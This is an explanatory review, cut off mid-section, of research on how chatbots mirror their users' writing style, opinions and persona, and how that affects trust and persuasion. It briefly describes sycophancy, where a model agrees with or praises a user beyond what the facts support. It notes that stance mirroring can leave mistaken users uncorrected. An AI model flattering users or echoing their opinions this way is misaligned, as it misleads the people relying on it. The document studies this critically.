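# How language models mirror their users, and what mirroring does to trust and persuasion

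## Three kinds of mirroring, and what "trust" means in these studies

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to what the user has typed. Their replies often come to resemble the user. They tend to answer slang with slang and a long formal question with a long formal answer, and they may repeat an opinion the user has stated. *Mirroring* means any change in a model's output that makes it more like the user. Researchers study it because resemblance might affect how much people like a chatbot, whether they believe it, and whether they act on its advice. But a model can resemble its user in one respect and not in another, and we often can't learn much about one kind of resemblance from evidence about another.

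Suppose a user types, "ngl nuclear power freaks me out, one screw up and a whole region is gone. why are we still building these things lol". Here are four possible replies.

| | Agrees that nuclear power is too risky | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes like the user** | "yeah same tbh, one bad day and you're stuck with the mess for decades. not worth the gamble imo" | "nah coal kills way more people every year tbh, even counting chernobyl. nuclear's one of the safer ones" |
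| **Writes differently** | "The concern is well founded. A severe accident can leave land uninhabitable for decades, and that risk outweighs the benefits of further construction." | "The evidence points the other way. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal, including the deaths from past accidents." |

*Style mirroring* means copying how the user writes (length, word choice, formality, dialect, tone), regardless of the reply's content. Both replies in the top row do this. *Stance mirroring* means moving toward the user's opinions, values or judgments. The left-hand column shows agreement, but that doesn't by itself establish stance mirroring, because a model might call nuclear power too risky no matter who asks. To detect stance mirroring, a researcher has to ask the same question as a user with the opposite view and see whether the answer changes. Sycophancy,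 which means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the facts or the model's own assessment support, requires a further test.

Comparing only two of the four replies can mislead. If people prefer the top-left reply to the bottom-right one, they may like the slang, the agreement, or both. Only a comparison within a single row or column isolates one ingredient. Even then the separation is imperfect, especially for tone. A reply that copies the user's alarm about reactors hints that there is something to be alarmed about, so it mirrors a little of the user's stance as well as their style.

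*Persona mirroring* means taking on the user's apparent personality, mood or identity. Our user comes across as an anxious person who jokes about it. A model could reply, in careful prose, that it is a worrier too and that accident reports trouble it, and then defend nuclear power. That reply copies the persona but not the style or the stance. In practice, persona and style overlap heavily because a chatbot expresses personality mainly through wording. In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) distinguish personality, which shapes how an assistant communicates, from opinion, which concerns what it communicates. To make a model seem introverted, they had to change its language, using fewer positive emotion words, fewer social words and more concrete phrasing.

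### Matching, adapting and personalization

A model can resemble the user from the first message (*matching*), or it can drift toward the user as the conversation goes on. Eder and colleagues studied matching with 1,000 British participants. Before each chat, the software randomly assigned the model an extroverted or introverted personality and a favourable or critical opinion on the topic, so only some participants got a model like themselves. The assignment stayed fixed throughout the conversation, which lasted three to five minutes.

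*Adapting* means becoming more like the user during the conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found this in real ChatGPT conversations. The model followed its users' function words (such as pronouns and articles) about twice as strongly as users followed the model's.

Random assignment makes matching easier to study, but results about matching may not apply to adapting, because users can notice a change in style. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, considers two opposing predictions. Theories of mimicry imply that an adaptive style should help. Expectancy violation theory, which concerns how people react when a partner behaves unexpectedly, suggests that users may see changes meant to show care as random or unstable.

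*Personalization* means giving a model information about the user so that it can tailor its replies. The replies need not resemble the user. If a model is told that our nuclear sceptic has an asthmatic child, it might write a polished paragraph about air pollution from coal. That argument is tailored to the user but matches neither their spelling nor their opinion. A study that finds tailored arguments persuasive is therefore not evidence that mirroring persuades. It may also matter whether the user knows about the tailoring. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, distinguish personalization by covert technical decisions from customization, in which users pick the features themselves.

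### What research on people predicts

Most expectations about mirroring chatbots come from research on human conversation. The broadest body of this work is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began to develop in the 1970s. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines convergence as adapting one's communication to become more similar to the other person, divergence as accentuating the differences, and maintenance as keeping one's own style. According to the theory, people converge to gain approval or to be easier to understand, and they diverge to mark a group identity or keep their distance.

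According to the theory, listeners welcome convergence when the speaker stops at what Gallois and colleagues call an optimal distance and when they credit the speaker with good intentions. Some roles call for difference, and patients, for example, do not expect doctors to talk like patients. The theory therefore predicts that users will like a chatbot's style mirroring up to a point, that this point will depend on whether they want a companion or an expert, and that the benefit will shrink if they take the mirroring for a sales technique. Giles and Gardikiotis call adjustment beyond what the listener wants overaccommodation, so it depends on the listener's judgment. *Over-convergence*, by contrast, is convergence above the level people show in comparable conversations, whether or not anyone minds. In a social robot experiment that Giles and Gardikiotis review, people rated overaccommodating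 robots more favourably than underaccommodating ones, so too much adjustment may be a smaller fault than too little.

In a 1982 study of pairs with unequal status, the lower-status speakers sped up and made their accents more standard, while the higher-status speakers did the reverse. The pairs diverged by objective measures, but the speakers believed they were converging. The lower-status speakers had adjusted to a stereotype of how high-status people talk. A chatbot told to sound like a teenager could make the same mistake. The similarity a designer intends, the similarity software measures and the similarity a user perceives therefore need separate checks.

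More simply, research on nonconscious mimicry suggests that users should like a chatbot more when it copies them, even if they don't notice. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) had students describe photographs with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. In one experiment, the partner rubbed their face or shook their foot, and the students tended to do the same without noticing. In another, the partner mirrored the posture and mannerisms of 37 students, who rated the partner's likability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 among 35 students whose partner sat neutrally. The mirrored students also thought the interaction went more smoothly. However, the experiment tested physical mimicry rather than copied language, and it measured liking rather than trust.

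Chartrand and Bargh ran the experiment because earlier evidence could not show what caused what. Observers had found, for example, that students who shared their teacher's posture reported more rapport. Shared posture might produce rapport, people who already get along might fall into the same posture, or something else might cause both. *The chameleon effect as social glue*, a later review, concludes that mimicry both creates affiliation and expresses it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build rapport into a machine, because if resemblance between two people is partly a by-product of their getting along, copying the resemblance may leave out what causes the rapport.

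Virtual reality allows a direct test of engineered resemblance because software can copy a person's movements exactly without changing anything else, which a human actor cannot reliably do. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, programmed avatars to repeat each participant's head and torso movements after a short delay. In their first study, with 50 people in the analysis, mimicking avatars got slightly higher ratings for rapport but not for trust. The second study had 40 people and an analysis plan registered in advance. The researchers calculated that it had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's, but they found no significant effect on rapport, liking or trust. This result shows that the effect of mimicry is less dependable than the phrase "social glue" suggests, although it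 does not show that verbal mirroring fails, since copying head movements is very different from copying vocabulary.

The third line of research concerns similarity that exists before anyone speaks. Similarity-attraction theory, which the psychologist Donn Byrne set out in 1971, holds that people are drawn to others they see as similar to themselves. It predicts that users will prefer a model that matches their opinions or personality. Accommodation theory borrowed from similarity-attraction theory to explain why convergence should make a speaker likable. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 results from 313 investigations. Attraction correlated at .47 with actual similarity and at .39 with perceived similarity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are large associations, but the effect of actual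 similarity was weaker once people had interacted and was not significant in existing relationships, while perceived similarity continued to predict attraction. A five-minute experiment with a new chatbot may therefore overstate the effect of matching on someone who has used it for a year.

All of this applies to chatbots only if people respond to machines somewhat as they respond to people, which Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued they do. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues tested similarity-attraction on 48 people using computers with dominant or submissive "personalities". They reported that a few cues were enough for people to respond as they would to similar human personalities. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social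 rules and expectations to computers". This idea became known as the "computers are social actors" theory.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the original CASA experiments and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emergent technology. Similarly, in *One size fits all?*, a task that measures considerate behaviour between people did not draw out the same behaviour toward a robot. However, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the social rules should still apply to chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. That expectation is reasonable, but the human findings are best treated as hypotheses about chatbots until they are tested on chatbots.

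### What the experiments measure

"Trust" can refer to several measurements. *Rated trust* is what people say on a questionnaire. It has a cognitive side, the belief that the model is competent and reliable, and an affective side, the feeling that it cares about the user. A person can have one without the other, for example by finding a chatbot kind but doubting its arithmetic. Eder and colleagues used a short scale for trust in automation and asked separately whether the chatbot was intelligent, capable and effective. They had another scale for warmth, which comes closest to the affective side. They also measured satisfaction with the conversation, which differs from trust because a person may enjoy a chat without believing much of it.

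*Reliance* is what people do with the model's answers, such as following its advice or leaving its errors uncorrected. Hale and Hamilton measured something like this by counting how often participants in a virtual maze followed an avatar's directions. Mimicry made no significant difference here either. A questionnaire could not have shown this, because what people say about a source may not match whether they follow its advice.

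Persuasion can also mean two different things. *Perceived persuasiveness* is how convincing people say the model was. *Attitude change* is how far their own opinion moved, measured before and after the conversation. Eder and colleagues recorded both and found that participants called a model more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further toward the model's when it disagreed with them. This is partly because someone who already agrees has little room to move. Still, a finding about perceived persuasiveness cannot be treated as a finding about attitude change.

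Studies in this literature often express the size of an effect in one of three ways. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 60% is ten points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the same rise takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, a 50% increase.

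The difference in liking that Chartrand and Bargh found among 72 people works out to a *d* of about 0.56. Eder and colleagues planned for a *d* of 0.2, which they class as small, and calculated that they needed about 900 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Many of the older experiments were far too small to reliably detect effects of that size, so their null results are weak evidence against an effect, and their positive results may well be overestimates.

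Whether higher trust is good for a user depends on how accurate the model is. A user who would answer 70% of a set of questions correctly alone does better by deferring to a model that is right 90% of the time, and worse by deferring to one that is right 50% of the time. Either model can write "ngl" and "tbh", so the slang doesn't help the user tell which one they have. If it raises reliance on both equally, it helps users of the first model and harms users of the second. Style mirroring could therefore do good where people wrongly distrust an accurate source. Stance mirroring is harder to defend on these grounds, because a model that repeats the user's opinions will also agree when the user is mistaken and most needs to hear otherwise.

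*The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* describes a laboratory experiment in which, in some pairs, one person imitated the other's nonverbal behaviour. The imitators gained more than people in pairs without imitation, and so did the pairs as a whole, but the people they imitated gained nothing.

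## How closely models copy users' wording and style

Most researchers who study style mirroring measure how similar two texts are in style by counting function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. People choose these words with little thought and use them whatever the topic, so the counts reflect style more than subject matter. The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into such categories. Researchers then use the counts to calculate one of two main measures, which can give opposite impressions of the same chatbot.

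### Two measures of copying

*Language style matching* (LSM) compares rates. If *a* is the percentage of words in one text that belong to a category, and *b* is the percentage in the other text, then

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose pronouns make up 10% of a user's words and 6% of the model's. The difference is 4 and the sum is 16, so the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Identical rates give 1, and a category that appears in only one of the texts gives 0. Researchers usually average the scores for eight or nine categories.

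Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the score unchanged, so a score of 0.75 could mean that the model moved toward the user, that the user moved toward the model, or that their styles were already this similar. LSM scores can also mislead when texts are short. If a ten-word reply contains one "not" and the user's message contains none, the negation score is 0. If both texts lack negations, the usual convention counts them as a perfect match. A model can therefore score well on an uncommon category because neither it nor its users use that category often.

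The directional measure compares how often a reply contains a feature after the user has just used it with how often replies contain it in general:

Convergence = P(reply has feature | user's turn had it) − P(reply has feature)

Here P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that". In a hypothetical set of 100 exchanges, 40 of the user's messages contain a negation. The model uses a negation in 50 of its replies, including 30 of its replies to those 40 messages. The first probability is 30/40, or 0.75, and the second is 50/100, or 0.50, so the model's convergence is 0.25. To find out whether the user follows the model, a researcher repeats the calculation with the user's next message in place of the reply. Only the directional measure can show who follows whom, because it gives a separate number for each side. The measure also accounts for the model's habits, since a model that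 negates constantly has a high value in both terms. But it can't distinguish copying from other reasons two texts might share a word, such as a common topic.

### Models in a person's place

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models take over one side of finished conversations. The conversations came from DailyDialog (everyday dialogues written by English learners), film scripts and radio interviews. A model read at least five turns, then wrote the next one and every second turn after that. In one dialogue, hotel staff ask a guest when to bring breakfast. The original guest answered "About seven thirty" and moved on to something else, while a small Llama model wrote "At 7:30 AM."

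With this design, each model reply can be compared with the original speaker's line at the same point. The researchers also drew lines at random from the same collection to see how much resemblance arises by chance. They tested sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, further trained to respond to requests. Testing each model on three collections gave 48 cases.

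Models' replies usually resembled the previous turn more than a random line did, and often more than the human reply did. Their convergence with the previous turn significantly exceeded the human level in 62.5% of cases for reply length and in 79.2% for token novelty, which is the share of words in a reply that did not appear in the previous turn (a lower share means more convergence). In the everyday dialogues, about 76% of the words in human replies were new, compared with 66% to 69% for the pretrained models. Models exceeded the human level less often on repeating proper nouns (35.4% of cases) and on individual categories of function words (between 10% and 56%).

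The 62.5% figure for length may be unreliable. The paper's printed length scores for the radio interviews are identical to those for the film scripts, which is almost certainly a mistake. All sixteen of those radio scores are above the human score, so they may account for about half of the 30 cases counted in the percentage. The researchers also cut replies off at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), which prevents the long answers that chatbots often give.

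The novelty result depends heavily on training. All 24 pretrained cases exceeded the human level of copying, but only 14 of the 24 instruction-tuned cases (58.3%) did. In the radio interviews, seven of the eight instruction-tuned models used more new words than the people they replaced. Since the public mostly uses instruction-tuned models, the 58.3% rate is more relevant to chatbots than the 79.2% rate for all 48 cases.

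Instruction-tuned models generally converged less on the other features too, except for proper nouns. In the everyday dialogues, proper-noun overlap with the previous turn was 1.5% for the human speakers and 3.7% to 6.7% for the instruction-tuned models. The pattern was the same in the films. But in the radio interviews, where people often repeat names, no model exceeded the human level by much, and most fell below it.

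Some of the apparent copying of function words may arise because LSM measures rare categories poorly. Pretrained models scored above people on quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), yet Blevins and colleagues found that the largest pretrained Llama model underused quantifiers to a similar extent whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of the human lines contained a quantifier, so a model that mostly leaves them out will often match by accident.

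### What the ChatGPT logs contain

Replacing one speaker in a finished conversation is still an artificial task, because the other speaker is answering somebody else. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins applied the directional measure to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The study sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. It compared these with human conversations from DailyDialog and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with computer problems over text chat. Blevins measured function words and the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection, limited where possible to nouns that have a synonym, so that the speaker had a choice of words.

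The English results were as follows.

| | ChatGPT following users | Users following ChatGPT | People in everyday dialogues | People in Ubuntu chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (average) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.020–0.022 |
| Negations only | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.011–0.012 |
| Frequent nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT's score for nouns was about three times its users' score. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to people, except on negations, where users followed ChatGPT more than people followed each other. ChatGPT also had a higher average than its users in all eight languages. Its function-word average ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, and its noun score from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese. The human comparison conversations were all in English, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT scored higher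 than a person would in the other languages.

*Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) scored English conversations from the same collection with LSM and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. ChatGPT averaged about 0.68. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 different models, the averages ran from 0.63 for an early Llama model to 0.72 for Claude 2. LIWC's developers give 0.83 to 0.94 as the usual range for human conversations, so by this measure chatbots resemble their users less than people resemble each other.

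Both results can be true. For example, a model might use 5% pronouns in its replies to a user whose messages contain 12%, and 3% in its replies to a user whose messages contain 4%. The model uses more pronouns with the user who uses more, and the directional measure detects this. But the model also keeps to its own, more impersonal register, so its LSM score with the first user, which reflects the remaining gap, is only 0.59.

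The human range of 0.83 to 0.94 is also a poor benchmark because LSM depends on the amount of text scored. When Blevins and colleagues used the same formula to score single lines from their three collections, the human speakers averaged only 0.53 to 0.54. Durandard and colleagues note that absolute scores depend on the setting. When they gave models a more controlled task, continuing 571 excerpts from novels, the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.82. Larger models did not score higher in either setting.

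### Most of the copying starts with the first reply

There is little evidence that models copy their users more as a conversation goes on, the way friends can with each other. Blevins fitted trends for ChatGPT and its users in each language and found a significant trend in only 10 of 32 cases, some upward and some downward. Durandard and colleagues found no rise in LSM. The only reliable change was a small drop between the first exchange and the second.

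*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) can explain that drop. The researchers analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a later ChatGPT model, each with at least five exchanges. For every turn, they calculated the rates of ten kinds of function word and compared them with the rates in the partner's previous turn. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use the categories in the same proportions. To isolate the resemblance specific to that conversation, they then subtracted the turn's similarity to a random turn in a different conversation.

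For GPT-4o's first reply, this gap was 0.171. Over the next ten turns it averaged 0.068 and stayed flat, while the users' gap averaged 0.037. The model thus does most of its adjusting as soon as it has read the opening message. (These averages look almost identical to Blevins's function-word scores of 0.068 and 0.035, but this is a coincidence, since one study reports differences in similarity and the other differences in probability.)

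Results for sentence structure are similar. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two sides' sentences became more alike in complexity over eight phases of a conversation. They used four measures, such as the distance between grammatically linked words. At least one measure showed convergence in four of five collections of human conversation, though in one of these only by a loose statistical threshold. No measure showed convergence in 7,850 English and 234 German chats with language models from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test detects only a gap that narrows over time, so it would miss a model that adjusts immediately and then stays at the same level.

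Wang and colleagues did find steady convergence in the chats with models when they compared the overall pattern of the four measures instead of each one separately. They found it in only one of the five human collections. This is hard to interpret as mirroring because the method can match a change in one side's sentence depth with a change in the other side's word distances, which a user would be unlikely to notice as resemblance.

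Models can gradually adapt to a conversation partner's style under some conditions. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, instructed two models to begin a conversation in different styles, and the models' sentence structures grew more alike as they talked. However, the instructions made the styles very different at the start, which left a lot of room to converge, and no human users took part.

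The users in Chen and colleagues' study drifted toward the model. Their similarity gap widened by about 0.004 per turn, entirely because of changes in "I" and "you" words. GPT-4o refers to itself relatively little, and users gradually did the same. The trend was positive in only 50.2% of conversations, so it is a slight average effect and not something that happens to most people. The drift appeared mainly in open-ended chats, not in coding or factual questions. Speakers in recorded telephone calls between strangers also said "I" less as they went on, which suggests that part of the drift comes from people warming up to a conversation.

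Blevins found no consistent drift of this kind among users, but the two findings need not conflict. If a user copies each reply to the same modest degree, Blevins's per-turn score stays flat, while the user's style may still move closer to the model's over time. The studies also covered different models and conversation lengths.

An experiment gives better evidence on whether a chatbot changes its users' style. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people talked to either a friendly or a direct version of the same chatbot. The friendly version wrote longer and more positive messages, but its users did not write longer messages, and there was no clear evidence that they adopted its style or vocabulary. Any short-term effect on users' wording therefore seems weak.

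### Does ChatGPT copy more than a person would?

Blevins's study shows that ChatGPT's wording depends on the user's. Whether this is over-convergence is less clear, because ChatGPT's conversations differ from the human ones in topic, task and length.

Topic and message length alone can make a model appear to copy its user. Suppose one conversation in ten is about financial markets. In those conversations, 30% of the user's short messages and 90% of the model's long replies contain the word "market", regardless of whether the other side has just used it. Nobody uses the word in the other conversations. After a user's message with "market", the chance that the reply contains it is 0.90, against 0.09 overall, so the model's convergence score is the difference, 0.81. The user's score is 0.30 − 0.03, or 0.27. The model appears to converge three times as strongly as the user, although neither copies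 the other. ChatGPT's actual score for nouns was also about three times its users' score.

The example shows that a shared topic and long replies could produce the whole gap, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT avoids copying nouns. The comparisons with human conversations don't rule this out, because an average exchange in the English WildChat sample contains roughly ten times as many tokens as one in the Ubuntu chats and fifteen times as many as one in DailyDialog.

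Many people also give ChatGPT text to work on. The frequent English nouns in Blevins's list include "code", "function", "file", "class" and "import". Someone who pastes in a program and asks for a correction will get most of the same words back, just as someone who asks a human editor to fix an essay will. Counting only nouns that have synonyms does little to exclude this overlap, since a programmer can't replace "import" with a synonym and expect the program to run. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median user message had 18 tokens but the mean was 324, because some users pasted in very long texts.

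Chen and colleagues subtracted the similarity between unrelated conversations, but they did not match them by topic. The users' gap was 0.055 in coding and factual conversations and 0.061 in creative writing, compared with 0.018 in the remaining mixed conversations. This suggests that the task accounts for part of the resemblance, even in function words.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* analyzes 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases, but language diverged in about 57%. A model and its user can stay on the same subject while their writing styles diverge, so a high noun score is weak evidence of a shared style.

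Long replies distort the function-word scores downward. The directional measure records only whether a word category appears, and almost every long reply contains a preposition. If 95% of replies contain one, the score can't exceed 0.05, no matter how closely the model follows the user. This probably explains why ChatGPT scored only 0.022 on prepositions but 0.213 on negations, which a long reply can easily omit. The average of 0.068 may therefore understate how much ChatGPT adjusts its function words, while the noun score of 0.442 very likely overstates how much it adjusts its vocabulary.

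A fairer test would give the same messages to ChatGPT and to people, and let both answer at similar length. The experiment by Blevins and colleagues comes closest, and in it the instruction-tuned models exceeded people on novelty in somewhat more than half of cases. Models seem to follow their users' wording, sometimes more than people would, but this evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT mirrors dramatically more than a person does. Blevins's chat data also come only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

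### Newer models and informal English

Tests on newer models point to much less mirroring, at least for slang, spelling and dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 287 Standard American English requests in informal English, formal English and six regional or social varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They kept the content of each request the same, so the topic could not explain differences between the replies. They also ignored any passage in a reply that shared four consecutive words with the request, which removes most simple repetition.

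The main score divides the change in the replies by the change in the requests. If rewriting a request in British English raises its rate of British spellings by 50 percentage points, and the rate in the replies rises by 5 points, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means the replies changed as much as the requests.

Five chatbots in public use scored at most 0.053 for informal English and at most 0.009 for African American English. They scored higher for British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and Nigerian Pidgin (0.116 to 0.502). Released models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, which are among the newer open models, scored 0.036 or less for informal English and about zero for African American English. So current models rarely match a user's informal style in response to a single request, for example by answering "ngl" with "tbh".

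The models can mostly write in a dialect when asked. When researchers asked OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write in African American English, it produced the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text. Without the instruction, the figure was about 1%. The study therefore measures a default that users or developers can change with an instruction.

These results don't directly contradict Blevins's, because the two studies measure different things. Kou and colleagues looked at markers of formality and dialect in answers to single requests. They did not measure function words, message length or long conversations, and their rewritten requests may contain more or fewer dialect features than real users' requests do. A chatbot could adopt a user's nouns and respond formally to a formal question, but still use Standard English with everyone. Still, many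 people would think first of dialect and slang when asked what it means to copy how someone writes, and the evidence suggests that recent models mirror those features too little rather than too much.

### Where the copying comes from

Blevins and colleagues propose that models copy style for a simpler reason than people, who do it to win approval according to accommodation theory. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Most documents keep roughly the same style, often because one person wrote them. A page that begins with British spelling usually keeps it, so a model predicts better if it continues the existing style. In a chat, the user's message is part of the text the model continues, so some of the user's style ends up in the reply.

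The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly, but several findings fit it. Pretrained models copied more than instruction-tuned ones in most of their comparisons. GPT-4o made its largest adjustment in its first reply, and continuing a text requires no time to build rapport. The models that took over one side of a conversation also wrote lines that resembled their own side's earlier lines more than their partner's, as the human speakers did. Continuing a transcript well involves keeping each speaker's style consistent. In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier replies are also part of the transcript, and they may keep its style steady after the first exchange.

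Pretrained models don't seem to continue all dialects equally readily. Kou and colleagues found that the pretrained version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling, 0.051 for Singlish vocabulary and 0.022 for African American English. One possible reason is that Singlish and African American English are rare in the training text, so the model has seen fewer documents that continue in them. The order also roughly follows the social prestige of the varieties. But British English differs from American English in this study mainly in spelling, while the other varieties differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the study can't separate the effect of prestige from that of the type of feature.

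Instruction tuning gives the model a style of its own. Developers train it on example replies, usually in standard and fairly formal English, and then on comparisons between better and worse replies. Kou and colleagues followed ten families of open models through these stages. In OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 to 0.120 after the example replies and to 0.058 after the comparisons. The score for informal English fell from 0.413 to 0.009. Formal requests still drew more formal replies at every stage, with a final score of 0.141. Some sensitivity to style therefore remains after instruction tuning, and it favours users who already write formally.

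Developers can also make models copy a user's style more closely. Durandard and colleagues did this with a method called Logit-Constrained Generation. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score (a logit). The method compares how often the reply has used each category of function word so far with a target rate, then adjusts the scores. If the target for pronouns is 10% and they make up only 6% of the reply, it raises their scores. If they exceed the target, it lowers them. On 300 prompts, this raised the average language style matching (LSM) score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 64.4% to 71.1%. Explaining LSM to the model and asking it to score highly achieved 67.2%, and asking it to be empathetic and supportive achieved 66.7%.

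Kou and colleagues first trained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on pairs of replies in which the better one always used the user's dialect. The trained model exaggerated Singlish, using on average 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the users' messages did, and inserted dialect into replies to people who had written in Standard English. When the researchers added pairs that penalised both errors, Singlish features fell to 0.79 times the users' level and the unwanted insertions disappeared. But replies in African American English still had only 0.17 times the users' level of dialect features, and the same training had little effect on the larger Qwen3-8B.

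## Whether matching a user's style raises trust

The usual argument for chatbots that copy their users' style is that people feel rapport, a sense of ease and connection, with those who talk as they do, and that they trust people they feel rapport with. If both claims are true, users should trust a chatbot more when it matches their style.

Research on human conversation only partly supports the idea that matching someone's style raises trust. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (Buckley McMahon, 2026) reviews several studies that measured language style matching (LSM). In hostage negotiations, higher LSM scores were associated with better outcomes. But in three experiments, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found no significant correlation between people's scores and how positively they rated their conversations. In a study of couples, higher scores were associated with more positive emotion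 when the couple discussed one partner's own worries, but with less positive emotion when they discussed a problem in the relationship. Matching may therefore reflect how engaged two people are, whether they are comforting each other or arguing.

The human evidence on trust is also mixed. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes studies of text chat in which pairs with high trust repeated more shared words than pairs with low trust. Later work found this mainly for certain words, such as positive ones, and found that similarity in negative words went with lower trust. These are correlations, so the trust may have come first. To test whether matching produces trust, researchers have to change a chatbot's style while keeping its opinions the same.

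### Voice assistants in 2019

The early experiments used spoken assistants, before large language models were widely used. In *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019), twenty people made requests of an assistant that an experimenter secretly operated from behind a screen. The experimenter scored the chattiness of each request from 1 to 5 and chose a reply at the same level. For a question about the weather, the tersest reply was "74 and clear." The chattiest began "Well, my sources are telling me" and added that the user could probably leave their jacket at home.

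Average trust rose from 4.0 before the session to 4.46 after it, on a seven-point scale with 4 as the neutral point. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that mirroring increases trust, but their design can't show this. They had no control group, and everyone gave their first trust rating before using a chatty version and a terse version of the assistant, followed by the mirroring one. The assistant had a human operator, so it probably worked well, and using an assistant that works well might raise trust whatever its style.

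The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that people always prefer their own style. Fourteen of the twenty participants preferred the chatty version to the terse one, although only twelve described themselves as chatty. That gap is only two people, but preferences also depended on the task, differing significantly for directions, weather and web searches but not for timers or factual questions.

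Hoegen and colleagues had thirty people talk for 15 to 20 minutes with an automated voice agent about topics such as their hobbies and a trip to London. The agent matched the style of half of them, and the other half served as a control group. To match a user's style, the agent's language model generated ten replies to each remark, usually close in meaning, and the software picked the one most similar to the user's recent speech in length, pronouns and repetition. The agent also followed changes in the user's pitch, loudness and speed.

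The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly (t(28) = 1.26, p = .22). If matching had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in 22% of such experiments, and researchers usually call a result significant only when this figure is below 5%. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. Average trust was about 0.46 standard deviations higher in the matching group (*d* = 0.46), which would be a useful gain if it were real. With 15 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is over twice the difference observed.

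Hoegen and colleagues did find higher trust in the matching agent among one type of speaker. They used the linguist Deborah Tannen's distinction between "high-consideration" speakers, who pause more and leave others room, and "high-involvement" speakers, who talk faster and louder and overlap with their partners. High-consideration speakers gave the matching agent an average trust rating of 4.56, compared with 3.6 for the control agent. High-involvement speakers rated the two about equally, at 4.3 and 4.36.

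The researchers predicted in advance that considerate speakers would benefit more, rather than searching the data for a group that fit. But the comparison involves nine people in one condition and five in the other. The test of whether the two types of speaker responded differently also missed significance (p = .079), so the finding at most justifies a larger study.

The agent also had faults that could hide a benefit of matching. It sometimes responded before people had finished their sentences, and speech overlapped in 11 of the 30 conversations. Hoegen and colleagues warn that matching can make such faults worse, because a user who gets a bad answer may become curt, and an agent that matches the curtness will annoy them further. The human finding about negative words suggests the same danger.

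### A fixed style against an adaptive one

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang tested turn-by-turn adaptation with a large language model. They had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Participants did not know that the chatbot had two versions with different styles.

In the fixed version, the model had the same instruction throughout, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". In the adaptive version, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and turned the result into a new instruction. Informal, sociable messages might lead to an instruction to use a casual, friendly and social tone.

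Brandt and Wang predicted that people would prefer the adaptive version, but participants were more satisfied with the fixed version (d = 0.35, p = .009) and found it more personal (p = .046) and more humanlike (p = .022). They even rated it better at adapting to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the version designed to adapt. The difference in trust fell just short of significance (p = .056), and the difference in rapport was not significant (p = .093).

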